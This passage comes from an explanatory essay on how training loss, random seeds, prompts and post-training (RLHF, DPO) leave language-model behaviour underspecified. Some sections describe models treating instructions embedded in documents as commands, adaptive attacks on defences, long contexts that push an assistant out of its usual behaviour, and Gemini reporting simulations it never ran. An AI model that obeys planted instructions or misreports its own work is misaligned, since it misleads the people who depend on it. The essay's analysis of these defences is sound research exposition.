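Unlike this language, web text contains typing errors, fragments and nonsense, so few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues accept that if every sequence has a nonzero probability, unlimited data would determine a single distribution. Their argument about in-context learning covers this case by considering models whose losses differ by a tiny amount.

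**In-context learning.** An earlier theory proved that, for a certain kind of artificial text, a perfect predictor would learn a task from examples in its prompt once there were enough of them. Let p be such a predictor. After n examples and a test question, it gives the right answer a probability a₁ and the runner-up a smaller probability a₂. Reizinger and colleagues construct another predictor q that matches p everywhere except at this last step, where it assigns

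q(right answer) = (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2

q(runner-up) = (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2

for some very small δ. If a₁ is 0.9 and a₂ is 0.06, both answers now get about 0.48, with the wrong one just ahead. Someone who always takes the likeliest answer will get the wrong one.

The change hardly affects the loss, because a document with exactly this structure is so rare. The proof bounds the divergence between the predictors:

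KL(p‖q) ≤ log(2/(1 − δ)) · cⁿ

Here c is a number below 1 that the probability of the separator between examples never exceeds at any point in the text. If c were a half, 30 examples would bring the bound below a billionth of a nat. However small a gap in loss a developer allows, once there are enough examples, some predictor within that gap gets the answer wrong.

This proof makes the same argument as the rare-token arithmetic and has similar limits. It shows that q exists, but not that training is likely to find it. The altered predictor also fails at only one point, since it still answers as p does after fewer examples. Real text is also full of quizzes, glossaries and tables, in which examples of a task follow one another, so a model that ignored such patterns would have a higher loss on many documents. The proof therefore applies best to unusual tasks and long prompts, and gives little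 reason to doubt that pretraining on real text produces some ability to learn from examples.

**Fine-tunability.** Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters and then respond differently to further training. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v. It returns its input unchanged both when u = v = 1 and when u = 10 and v = 0.1, so no test of the outputs can distinguish these two versions. Suppose we then fine-tune each version on an example whose target is slightly larger than the current output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, so a small step changes their product in proportion to u² + v². This sum is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the same example changes the second version's output about 50 times as much.

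### Equal loss, unequal use

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) had already found such differences in trained networks in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss. They trained models to restore missing words, as BERT does, until the loss was close to that minimum. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations, leaving the model unchanged, to measure how much useful information the representations held.

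The lowest possible loss for text from an artificial grammar was 3.196. In two tasks, A and B, a classifier had to identify grammatical categories at certain positions in a sentence's structure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

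The adversarial training added an objective designed to worsen later performance without raising the pretraining loss. The "lookup table" is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is just the list of correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks. So a model can predict the text perfectly without having a representation from which a simple classifier can read off the grammar.

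Liu and colleagues also found differences without deliberately spoiling the model. Accuracy kept rising with more training after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models were also 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, across three kinds of text.

Liu and colleagues explain these results by how training moves between solutions with the same loss. Even a perfect language model has a loss above zero, so each batch of examples keeps shifting its parameters. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these shifts gradually move the parameters towards flatter regions, where small changes hardly raise the loss. In their experiments, flatter models were generally more useful. On a third grammatical task, the standard model scored 55.7 per cent and had a measured sharpness of 8.0, while the adversarial model scored 50.2 per cent and had a sharpness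 of 19.3.

A small theoretical example suggests why flatness might help. In a language of matched brackets, a network can restore a missing bracket either by counting left and right brackets or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods can achieve a perfect loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution counts the brackets, and that what it learned carries over to strings with unmatched brackets.

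All members of F* have the same loss, so which one a developer gets depends on the training procedure, which may favour good ones. This helps explain why language models are more useful than their objective alone would guarantee. But developers haven't specified this tendency as a requirement, and Liu and colleagues observed it on simplified text. They say that reaching the minimum loss on real large-scale data is still too expensive. Above the minimum, equal loss constrains behaviour even less, because two models can have the same average loss while making errors in different places.

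### Abilities that depend on the seed

In the artificial experiments, researchers often produced the difference on purpose. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead changed only the random seed. To see the whole distribution of results, they trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one that had not.

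Their experiment on English grammar is a good example of underspecification. A network learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. It could do this by moving the main verb's auxiliary or by moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules turn "the dog will bark" into "will the dog bark?", but they give different results for "the dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "will the dog that can swim bark?", and moving the first one gives "can the dog that swim will bark?" All the question examples in training fit both rules.

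Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies at each setting. With three layers, the networks scored around 70 per cent on the sentences that separate the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most copies scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. Some of the other training sentences gave indirect evidence for the correct rule. More copies learned that rule when the share of these sentences was larger, but some still learned the wrong one even when all the other sentences favoured the correct rule.

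To study a real language model without pretraining it many times, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller models' scores formed two clusters. One was near zero because those models didn't answer in the required format, and the other was at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth hump.

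With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around or above chance. So did the smaller models when questions made up more than 20 per cent of the text. These runs share most of their pretrained parameters, so they are not independent pretraining runs, and the ability in question was mainly answering in the right format. They are still good evidence that average loss can look uniform when only some copies have a particular ability.

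Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar effect in fully pretrained language models. They used the Pythia models, an open family built for research, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the seed. All ten models learned it at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, though at different points in training.

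The ability appeared suddenly, when certain attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction, learned to attend to the right tokens. For this task, one head had to attend to the previous token and another had to find the earlier copy of the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a model had acquired an ability and inserted them into the version saved just before, which recovered most of the missing performance. At least for these simple tasks, then, lucky and unlucky seeds differ largely in whether, and when, particular heads learn particular patterns.

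### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Accurate predictions also may not show what a model has learned about the system that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces acting on the planets, which follow from Newton's law of gravitation, and it did badly. When they searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they found not Newton's law but different, physically meaningless formulas for different samples of solar systems.

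Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned shortcuts suited to predicting orbits. A model that calculated gravitational forces could have predicted the orbits just as well, so the training task allowed the shortcuts but didn't require them. The experiment measures how a model transfers to a related task after fine-tuning, and a failure doesn't prove that the network contains nothing resembling Newton's law. The model was also trained only on orbits, whereas the training data for a model trained on the web will include text about Newton. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from good predictions that a model will apply the right principle when the task changes.

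### Evidence of stability

Other research has found more consistency between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes. Performance on standard tasks, the linguistic information in the models' representations and the phases of training were all highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. Developers who retrain such a model can usually expect much the same general abilities.

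This is consistent with the results of Baherwani and colleagues, who worked with the same family of models. They tested whether a model could complete a single sequence, whereas a benchmark averages over many questions. Their results also show stability in one respect, since the differences on the repetition task disappeared as the models grew. Copying a sequence helps to predict much text, so learning to do it lowers the loss, and larger models learned it earlier and more reliably.

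*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues for convergence on a broader scale. It compares which inputs different networks represent as similar, and finds that larger and more capable models agree more, even when one was trained on images and another on text. If this trend continues, the members of F* may come to organise common concepts in similar ways. Models that agree in this way could still behave differently. For example, two models could represent medicines in much the same way but differ over whether to include a warning.

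Together, the studies suggest that scale helps most with abilities that lower the loss on plenty of text, and is less likely to remove differences that don't affect the loss. The grammar experiment is consistent with this, since the larger networks divided more sharply between the two rules. So is an experiment in which D'Amour and colleagues took a large image model pretrained on 300 million pictures and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same starting point. Across the runs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test but 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

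These experiments don't show how much the largest language models would vary between seeds. The Pythia runs stop at 410 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues replaced only a few layers because fully retraining larger models with many seeds is so expensive. Base training for the larger Olmo 3 model took 47 days, so training it with ten seeds at that pace would occupy the same machines for well over a year.

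## How far can a prompt control what a model does?

Few developers can afford to retrain a large model to get different behaviour, but anyone who uses one can change its prompt. A prompt changes the context, and so the model's prediction of what comes next, without changing the model's parameters. For a base model, a prompt works like the opening of a document, and its wording is evidence about what kind of document is being continued.

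Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this down for a corpus that mixes several sources:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

The sum runs over the possible sources f, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The first factor is the probability of the token if the text comes from f. The second is the probability that f is the source, given the text so far, which researchers often call the model's belief about f. If the text comes from a mixture of sources, the equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any predictor that minimises the pretraining loss. The context is the model's only evidence about f, so the belief, as Castillo and colleagues put it, "belongs to whoever writes the context".

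### Three sentences of evidence

Suppose half of a corpus is hurried forum posts and half is edited reference articles. After a particular question, the token that answers it correctly has a probability of 0.9 in the articles and 0.1 in the posts. If the model has no clue to the source, its best estimate of that probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If a sentence added before the question is four times as likely to appear in a reference article as in a forum post, Bayes' rule raises the odds on a reference article from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. The token's probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Each further sentence multiplies the odds by four again if it favours a reference article just as strongly and the sentences are independent given the source.

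| Sentences added | Probability of a reference article | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.888 |

These sentences only change how much weight each source gets and contain no information about the answer, so the token's probability can't rise above 0.9, its probability in the better source.

A sentence in a prompt that is equally common in two kinds of source does not make the model favour either. A sentence describing the behaviour the user wants may even favour the wrong source, since a page that opens by promising nothing but the truth is perhaps more likely to come from a crank than from an encyclopedia. A base model has no separate mechanism for obeying such a sentence and can only continue the kind of page on which the sentence tends to appear.

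### Learning a task from examples

The same reasoning offers an explanation of in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) discuss prompts such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completed with "Polish". They propose that pretraining on coherent documents forces a model to infer what each document is about, because a biography continues differently from a recipe, and that the model infers what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way.

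Their theory replaces real text with artificial documents. Each document has a hidden "concept" θ, which sets the probabilities with which one token follows another. (Technically, each concept is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each.) The prompt consists of n examples generated from one concept, θ*. Bayes' rule gives every other concept a weight, relative to θ*, of

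exp(n · r(θ))

where r(θ) is the average, per example, of the logarithm of how much likelier the prompt is under θ than under θ*. If r(θ) tends to a negative number, the weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and only θ* is left. The forum source in the worked example has r = −log 4, so three sentences reduce its relative weight to 1/64.

A prompt made of examples joins pieces of text in ways that ordinary documents rarely do. Biographies move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, but hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt listing people's nationalities might. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most likely answer still converges to the best one if each example carries more information about the concept than these unnatural joins destroy. Longer examples help because they contain more ordinary text for every join. The proof assumes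 that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data. Reizinger and colleagues used this theorem to build their altered predictor, which fails once a prompt contains enough examples.

Small networks trained on such artificial text behaved much as the theory predicts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. Prompts could select among the concepts these networks had learned but could not add new ones. A large language model's training text is much more varied, so it is hard to say which tasks are absent from it.

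Two results from the same experiments fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, although the order carried no information about the concept. Networks with the same loss also differed in how well they learned from prompts. With one vocabulary, transformers of 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text but scored 81 and 85 per cent. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly higher loss of 1.35 and scored 96 per cent.

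### Authors, simulators and roles

In real text, f is more often a person with opinions and purposes than a website. Andreas (2022) illustrates this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single writer, and the text never states which type of writer it is.

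Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. Its outputs contradicted one another, but individual outputs were mostly consistent with a particular type of author: 31 per cent with the first, 33 per cent with the second, and 36 per cent only with the undiscriminating third. After five propositions, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

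In Andreas's view, beliefs belong only to the authors such a network models, so it makes little sense to ask what the network as a whole believes. He gives a similar example from a version of GPT-3. Given a prompt in which Pat is a physicist watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, the model wrote that Pat expects them to land together. When the prompt was changed so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that Pat is wrong. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of this kind, and he opens the paper with an output that no coherent author could have written.

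The model also generates part of its own context. If it happens to produce a sentence claiming that swedes are sentient, the text that follows has to be consistent with an author who believes that, even if nothing had determined the author's belief beforehand. A chance early word can therefore influence the rest of the output as a prompt would.

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay published under the pseudonym janus, generalises the idea. Earlier writers on AI safety had debated whether advanced systems would be agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders or oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT is instead a simulator, which has no goals of its own but produces characters and processes, called simulacra, that may have them. The distinction matters for control because evidence about one simulacrum is not evidence about the others. For example, a model that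 has played a careful adviser for an hour can still play a careless one.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed a more cautious vocabulary in *Role Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, so that one can say the character "believes" or "wants" something without attributing beliefs or wants to the network. In their best-known example, a chatbot says that it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the user gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one.

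These accounts describe base models best, because post-training makes one role far more likely than the others. The persona selection model is an attempt to describe that process. The accounts are also easier to illustrate than to test, because almost any output is consistent with some character. The Bayesian account makes more specific predictions, and researchers have found cases where those predictions fail.

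### Where the Bayesian picture fails

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. After n observations, its prediction for the next one must equal its prediction for any later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin. It can predict toss 51 directly, or it can generate tosses 51 to 99 and then predict toss 100. Averaged over many runs, the predictions should agree, because the generated tosses add no information about the coin. If they differ, the model has in effect learned something from tosses it generated itself.

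Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Most models passed when they generated 25 coin tosses, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures became common at 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version about patients' symptoms. GPT-3 did better on the coin tosses than its instruction-tuned successors, possibly because of the difference in training. The datasets were small and deliberately artificial, and the models are now old.

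Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these failures but question how much they matter. They measure how much more log loss a model incurs than an exact Bayesian predictor. For a single ordering of the examples, the expected extra loss is the sum of the extra loss that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all orderings and a non-negative penalty for using only one. After 256 coin tosses, the total extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 0.011 for a 14-billion-parameter version, with probabilities adjusted slightly to keep them above zero. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the running frequency of heads.

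This argument defends the theory well as a description of average behaviour, but it defends the use of prompts to control a model less well. As with the warning that affects one token in a billion, a small average loss can hide a large effect in a few contexts. A developer ships one prompt with its examples in one order, and good average behaviour doesn't guarantee that this particular prompt will work.

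*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem of Xie and colleagues applies to an ideal predictor under stated assumptions, and doesn't establish that arbitrary prompts in ordinary language lead to Bayesian inference. Post-training takes a model further from the theorem's setting, because the model is no longer trained to match the distribution of any corpus. For an assistant, the mixture equation is an approximate model of behaviour that researchers have to check.

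A model may also be able to apply Bayes' rule when asked, which is a different ability. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein classes, the exact probabilities linking each class to experimental results, and a series of results, and asked for the probability of each class. By the end of the series, models that had to answer immediately gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. When recent models could reason at length first, their answers were almost exact. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools reported the output of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it ran them and came close to the right answer.

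These are calculations that a model writes out, and they reveal little about how context shifts its next-token probabilities. In another test, more relevant to prompting, Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically related events, sometimes in separate chats and sometimes in a single one. Across separate chats, the answers often broke elementary rules of probability. Within one chat, Gemini's rate of violations fell to 10 per cent, and Gemma 4, a smaller open model, broke the rules in one scenario out of 30. The models could keep their answers consistent when earlier answers were in the context, but they had no stable set of probabilities across chats.

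### Format, wording and what users leave out

Deployed assistants follow instructions far better than base models do, but details that no user would regard as instructions can still affect them. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave models the same tasks in formats that differed only in details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between fields. The accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model varied by up to 76 percentage points. All the formats meant the same thing, so clearer instructions can't explain the difference. The 76-point gap is an extreme case, and the model is now three years old.

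More recently, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flipping the Dialogue* that users rarely state everything they want at the outset. Users type as little as they can, word things oddly and add details as they go. Researchers who test assistants in conversation usually prompt another assistant to play the user, but it tends to give clear and complete instructions. To get a more realistic user, Naous and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT.

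GPT-4o then tried to solve coding and mathematics problems in conversation with each kind of simulated user. It succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time when the prompted assistant played the user and 57.4 per cent when the trained user model did. Some of the drop may come from the simulated user garbling details that a real user would have got right. Even so, a test with tidy prompts probably overstates how well an assistant will do for people who write untidy ones.

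The comparison also directly tests how far a prompt can move a model out of its usual role. The assistants were prompted to split information across messages, be brief and make occasional typing errors, but their first messages remained much alike. On a measure of how seldom first messages reuse one another's words, real users scored 94.0 per cent, the trained user model 94.6 and GPT-4o 74.4. Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants were worse at simulating users.

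Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measured how well each model predicted what real users wrote in a separate set of conversations (lower is better). Given a summary of what the user wanted, the prompted Llama 3 assistant had a perplexity of 36.3 and the trained user model 7.4, a difference of about 1.6 nats per token. Training on users' messages therefore produced a much better predictor than prompting with a description of users did. Post-training is not the only reason for the gap, because the Llama 3 base model did slightly worse than the assistant, at 40.9.

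Developers also leave requirements out of their prompts. A prompt for a travel assistant may ask for a three-day itinerary without mentioning that museums have closing days. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Chenyang Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models met such unstated requirements 41.1 per cent of the time. But when the model or the prompt changed, results were twice as likely to get worse if the prompt left requirements out as if it included them, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

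The prompt, like the training objective, is underspecified, and the model's defaults fill the gap. A developer who tests the prompt and likes the result has checked the defaults of only one version of one model. Writing down every requirement helps only partly, because *What Prompts Don't Say* also found that models follow long lists of requirements less reliably and that requirements can conflict.

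### Overshoot and side effects

A prompt can have the intended effect and still give poor control if the effect is too strong or other things change with it. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They score a text on several scales, such as reading difficulty and formality, and ask a model to rewrite it to reach particular scores. They then score the new text on the same scales.

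A user might ask a model to rewrite a text with a reading difficulty of 10 and a formality of 7 so that the difficulty falls to 6 and the formality stays the same. If the model returns a text with a difficulty of 4 and a formality of 5, it has lowered the difficulty by 2 more than the user wanted, and lowered the formality by 2 when it should have stayed fixed. The distance from the target is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The new text would still pass a test that checked only whether it was easier to read.

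Chang and colleagues found that even strong models caused side effects of this sort. Better prompts, choosing the best of several outputs and further training all helped to varying degrees, but the side effects remained a problem. The mixture equation suggests one reason. Easy text in a training corpus is often informal, so a request for easy text also makes an informal source more likely. To get easy but formal text, the prompt has to supply evidence for a combination that may be rare.

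Prompts are still hard to beat. The main alternative that leaves a model's parameters unchanged is activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the values the network computes as it runs. Castillo and colleagues cite AxBench, a comparison in which this kind of steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. They report stronger steering from a control channel built in during pretraining, but anyone starting from an ordinary pretrained model can't use this method.

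### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives the developer's system prompt, the user's message, any documents and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens, whereas an ordinary computer program can keep its commands separate from its data. The special tokens that mark where each part begins are part of that sequence too, and they influence the next prediction in the same way as the rest.

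Castillo and colleagues attribute several familiar failures, in which a model treats data as an instruction, to this design. This can happen by accident. Suppose an editor asks an assistant to proofread a questionnaire that includes the line "Answer each question in one sentence." The line is part of the material, but it is phrased as a request, so the assistant may start answering the questions. To avoid this mistake, it has to infer from the context whose words the line represents.

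In the mixture equation, the belief p(f | context) depends on the whole context, so a developer only partly controls it. A system prompt can give early evidence for one kind of behaviour, but all later text adds further evidence, whether or not its author knows or cares what the system prompt contained. Castillo and colleagues also discuss "context momentum", in which the most likely continuation of the text so far conflicts with the one the developer wants.

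### Long contexts

Behaviour may not change steadily even when evidence arrives steadily. If the second source in the worked example were rare, with starting odds of 1 to 999, it could represent a behaviour that post-training has made very unlikely. Each new sentence is again four times more likely under the rare source, which gives the token a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.1 under the first source.

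| Sentences added | Probability of the rare source | Probability of the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.204 | 0.263 |
| 6 | 0.804 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

All ten sentences carry the same amount of evidence, but the first two and last two barely change the token's probability, while the fifth and sixth raise it by nearly half.

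Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, observed this pattern in chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They filled the context with growing numbers of examples of a pattern that a model would not normally follow, such as a sentiment task with the labels exchanged. Behaviour changed slowly, then suddenly, and then levelled off. They describe it with the equation

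log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and b is the log odds of the behaviour before any of them. The constant γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional examples lose force. The table corresponds to α = 0, in which case every example counts in full. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence accumulates more slowly than that. If α were 0.5, for instance, the rare source would need about 25 sentences to reach even odds instead of 5.

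In the same equation, activation steering adds to b, which shifts the point at which behaviour changes. The extended equation predicted the main model's behaviour in settings not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples at which behaviour changes, with a correlation of 0.97. The equation has several adjustable constants and covers only choices between two behaviours. It also fits averages over many contexts better than single ones, and can't predict exactly when behaviour will change in a particular conversation.

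The flat start of the curve is a problem for developers because an assistant that behaves the same after two examples as after none may be close to a change or far from one, and short test conversations will not reveal which. A change can also happen without a user trying to cause it. A long working session accumulates documents, error messages and the model's own replies, any of which may be evidence for a kind of text in which the assistant's usual behaviour is less likely.

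### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers have responded by training models to give some parts of the context priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ranked the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and documents. They trained models to follow lower-level instructions that were compatible with the higher-level ones and to ignore those that conflicted with them.

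This training made GPT-3.5 much more likely to follow the higher-priority instructions. The improvement extended to kinds of conflict that the training examples had not covered, and the model lost little general ability. Such training makes the special tokens influence the model more than the same amount of other text would. In the questionnaire example, it makes the assistant more likely to treat the line as material to proofread.

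Other researchers have tried to make it easier for models to tell instructions from data. StruQ, by Chen and colleagues (2025), puts the two in separate, marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only what is in the instruction part. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues (2026), applies a fixed mathematical transformation to the numbers that represent each token of data, so the same word enters the network in a different form depending on whether it is part of an instruction or data.

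All of these methods still rely on training to determine how the model uses the distinction. Castillo and colleagues note that people who adapt their attacks to a model's defences still find weaknesses in post-trained models. A ranking also settles only conflicts between instructions someone has given, so something else must lead the travel assistant to check which day the museum is closed.

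## How much does post-training settle?

A travel assistant that checks museum closing days without being asked is following a default, and developers set many such defaults in post-training. Post-training changes the model's parameters, so it affects every conversation, whereas a prompt affects only one. It also adds information about what somebody wanted from the model, which the pretraining text lacks.

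### What each stage adds

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss but replaces the web text with demonstrations of good responses. These demonstrations leave out the careless itineraries that web text mixes with careful ones. They also teach the model to follow a request with an answer.

A demonstration gives no information about how bad the alternatives would be. Training still weights every token equally, so a model that copied the style of the itineraries but got the closing days wrong would predict most of their tokens well.

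Comparisons supply some of the missing information. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The judgements also cover mistakes the model itself makes, which may never appear in human demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

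P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores mean people choose each response half the time. With a gap of 1, they choose the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95 per cent. Once the scores fit the recorded choices, the reward model supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, extending a limited number of human judgements to responses no person has seen. When a program checks the answers instead, the reward adds information about correctness rather than opinion.

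### Reward against divergence

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model p is trained to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(p‖p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model this stage started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows as p moves away from p_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

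The best possible model for this objective has a simple form:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(p‖p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p*, so p* maximizes the objective.

The reward therefore multiplies the reference model's probabilities and does not replace them. Suppose the reference model gives a common answer a probability of 0.99 and a better answer 0.01. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x), so after training the odds on the better answer are

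(0.01/0.99) · exp(reward gap/β)

For even odds, the better answer needs a reward advantage of β log 99, or about 4.6β.

| Reward advantage of the better answer | Its probability after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2.3β | 0.09 |
| 4.6β | 0.50 |
| 6.9β | 0.91 |
| 9.2β | 0.99 |

How much human agreement this requires depends on β. If β is 1, a gap of 4.6 means that people prefer the better answer 99 times in 100, and even then the model gives it only half the time. If β is 0.1, which penalises divergence less, the gap only has to be 0.46, meaning that people prefer the better answer 61 times in 100. With the same β, an answer that people prefer 75 times in 100 ends up with a probability of 0.998, so the model almost never gives the answer that the minority prefers.

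If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero whatever the answer's reward. Very rare answers are also a problem in practice, because the model has to produce a response before training can reinforce it. A response with a one-in-a-million probability has only about an 8 per cent chance of appearing in 80,000 samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied the process in a simplified setting and also found that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

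### Preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Olmo 3's developers used, starts from the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange it to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(p*(y | x)/p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term Z(x) cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

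−log σ(β log(p(w | x)/p_ref(w | x)) − β log(p(l | x)/p_ref(l | x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model or newly generated text. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or improved on RLHF in summarising and dialogue. DPO adds no information about what people want beyond what the comparisons contain.

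The DPO loss also does not fully determine behaviour. Suppose a reference model gives the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt a probability of 0.4 each, and all other responses a total of 0.2. Two trained models could then assign the following probabilities.

| Model | Preferred response | Rejected response | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Model A | 0.72 | 0.072 | 0.208 |
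| Model B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

In both trained models, the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss on this pair. But Model B mostly writes responses that appear in no comparison, and it gives the preferred response half as often as before training. Comparisons covering every possible response would rule this out, but real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the outcome depends partly on how training happens to generalise.

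### Rewards that agree on the test data

Preferences don't determine a unique reward either. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every comparison between those responses unchanged. In general, comparisons determine the reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x only up to an added term C(x), which depends on the prompt but not the response.

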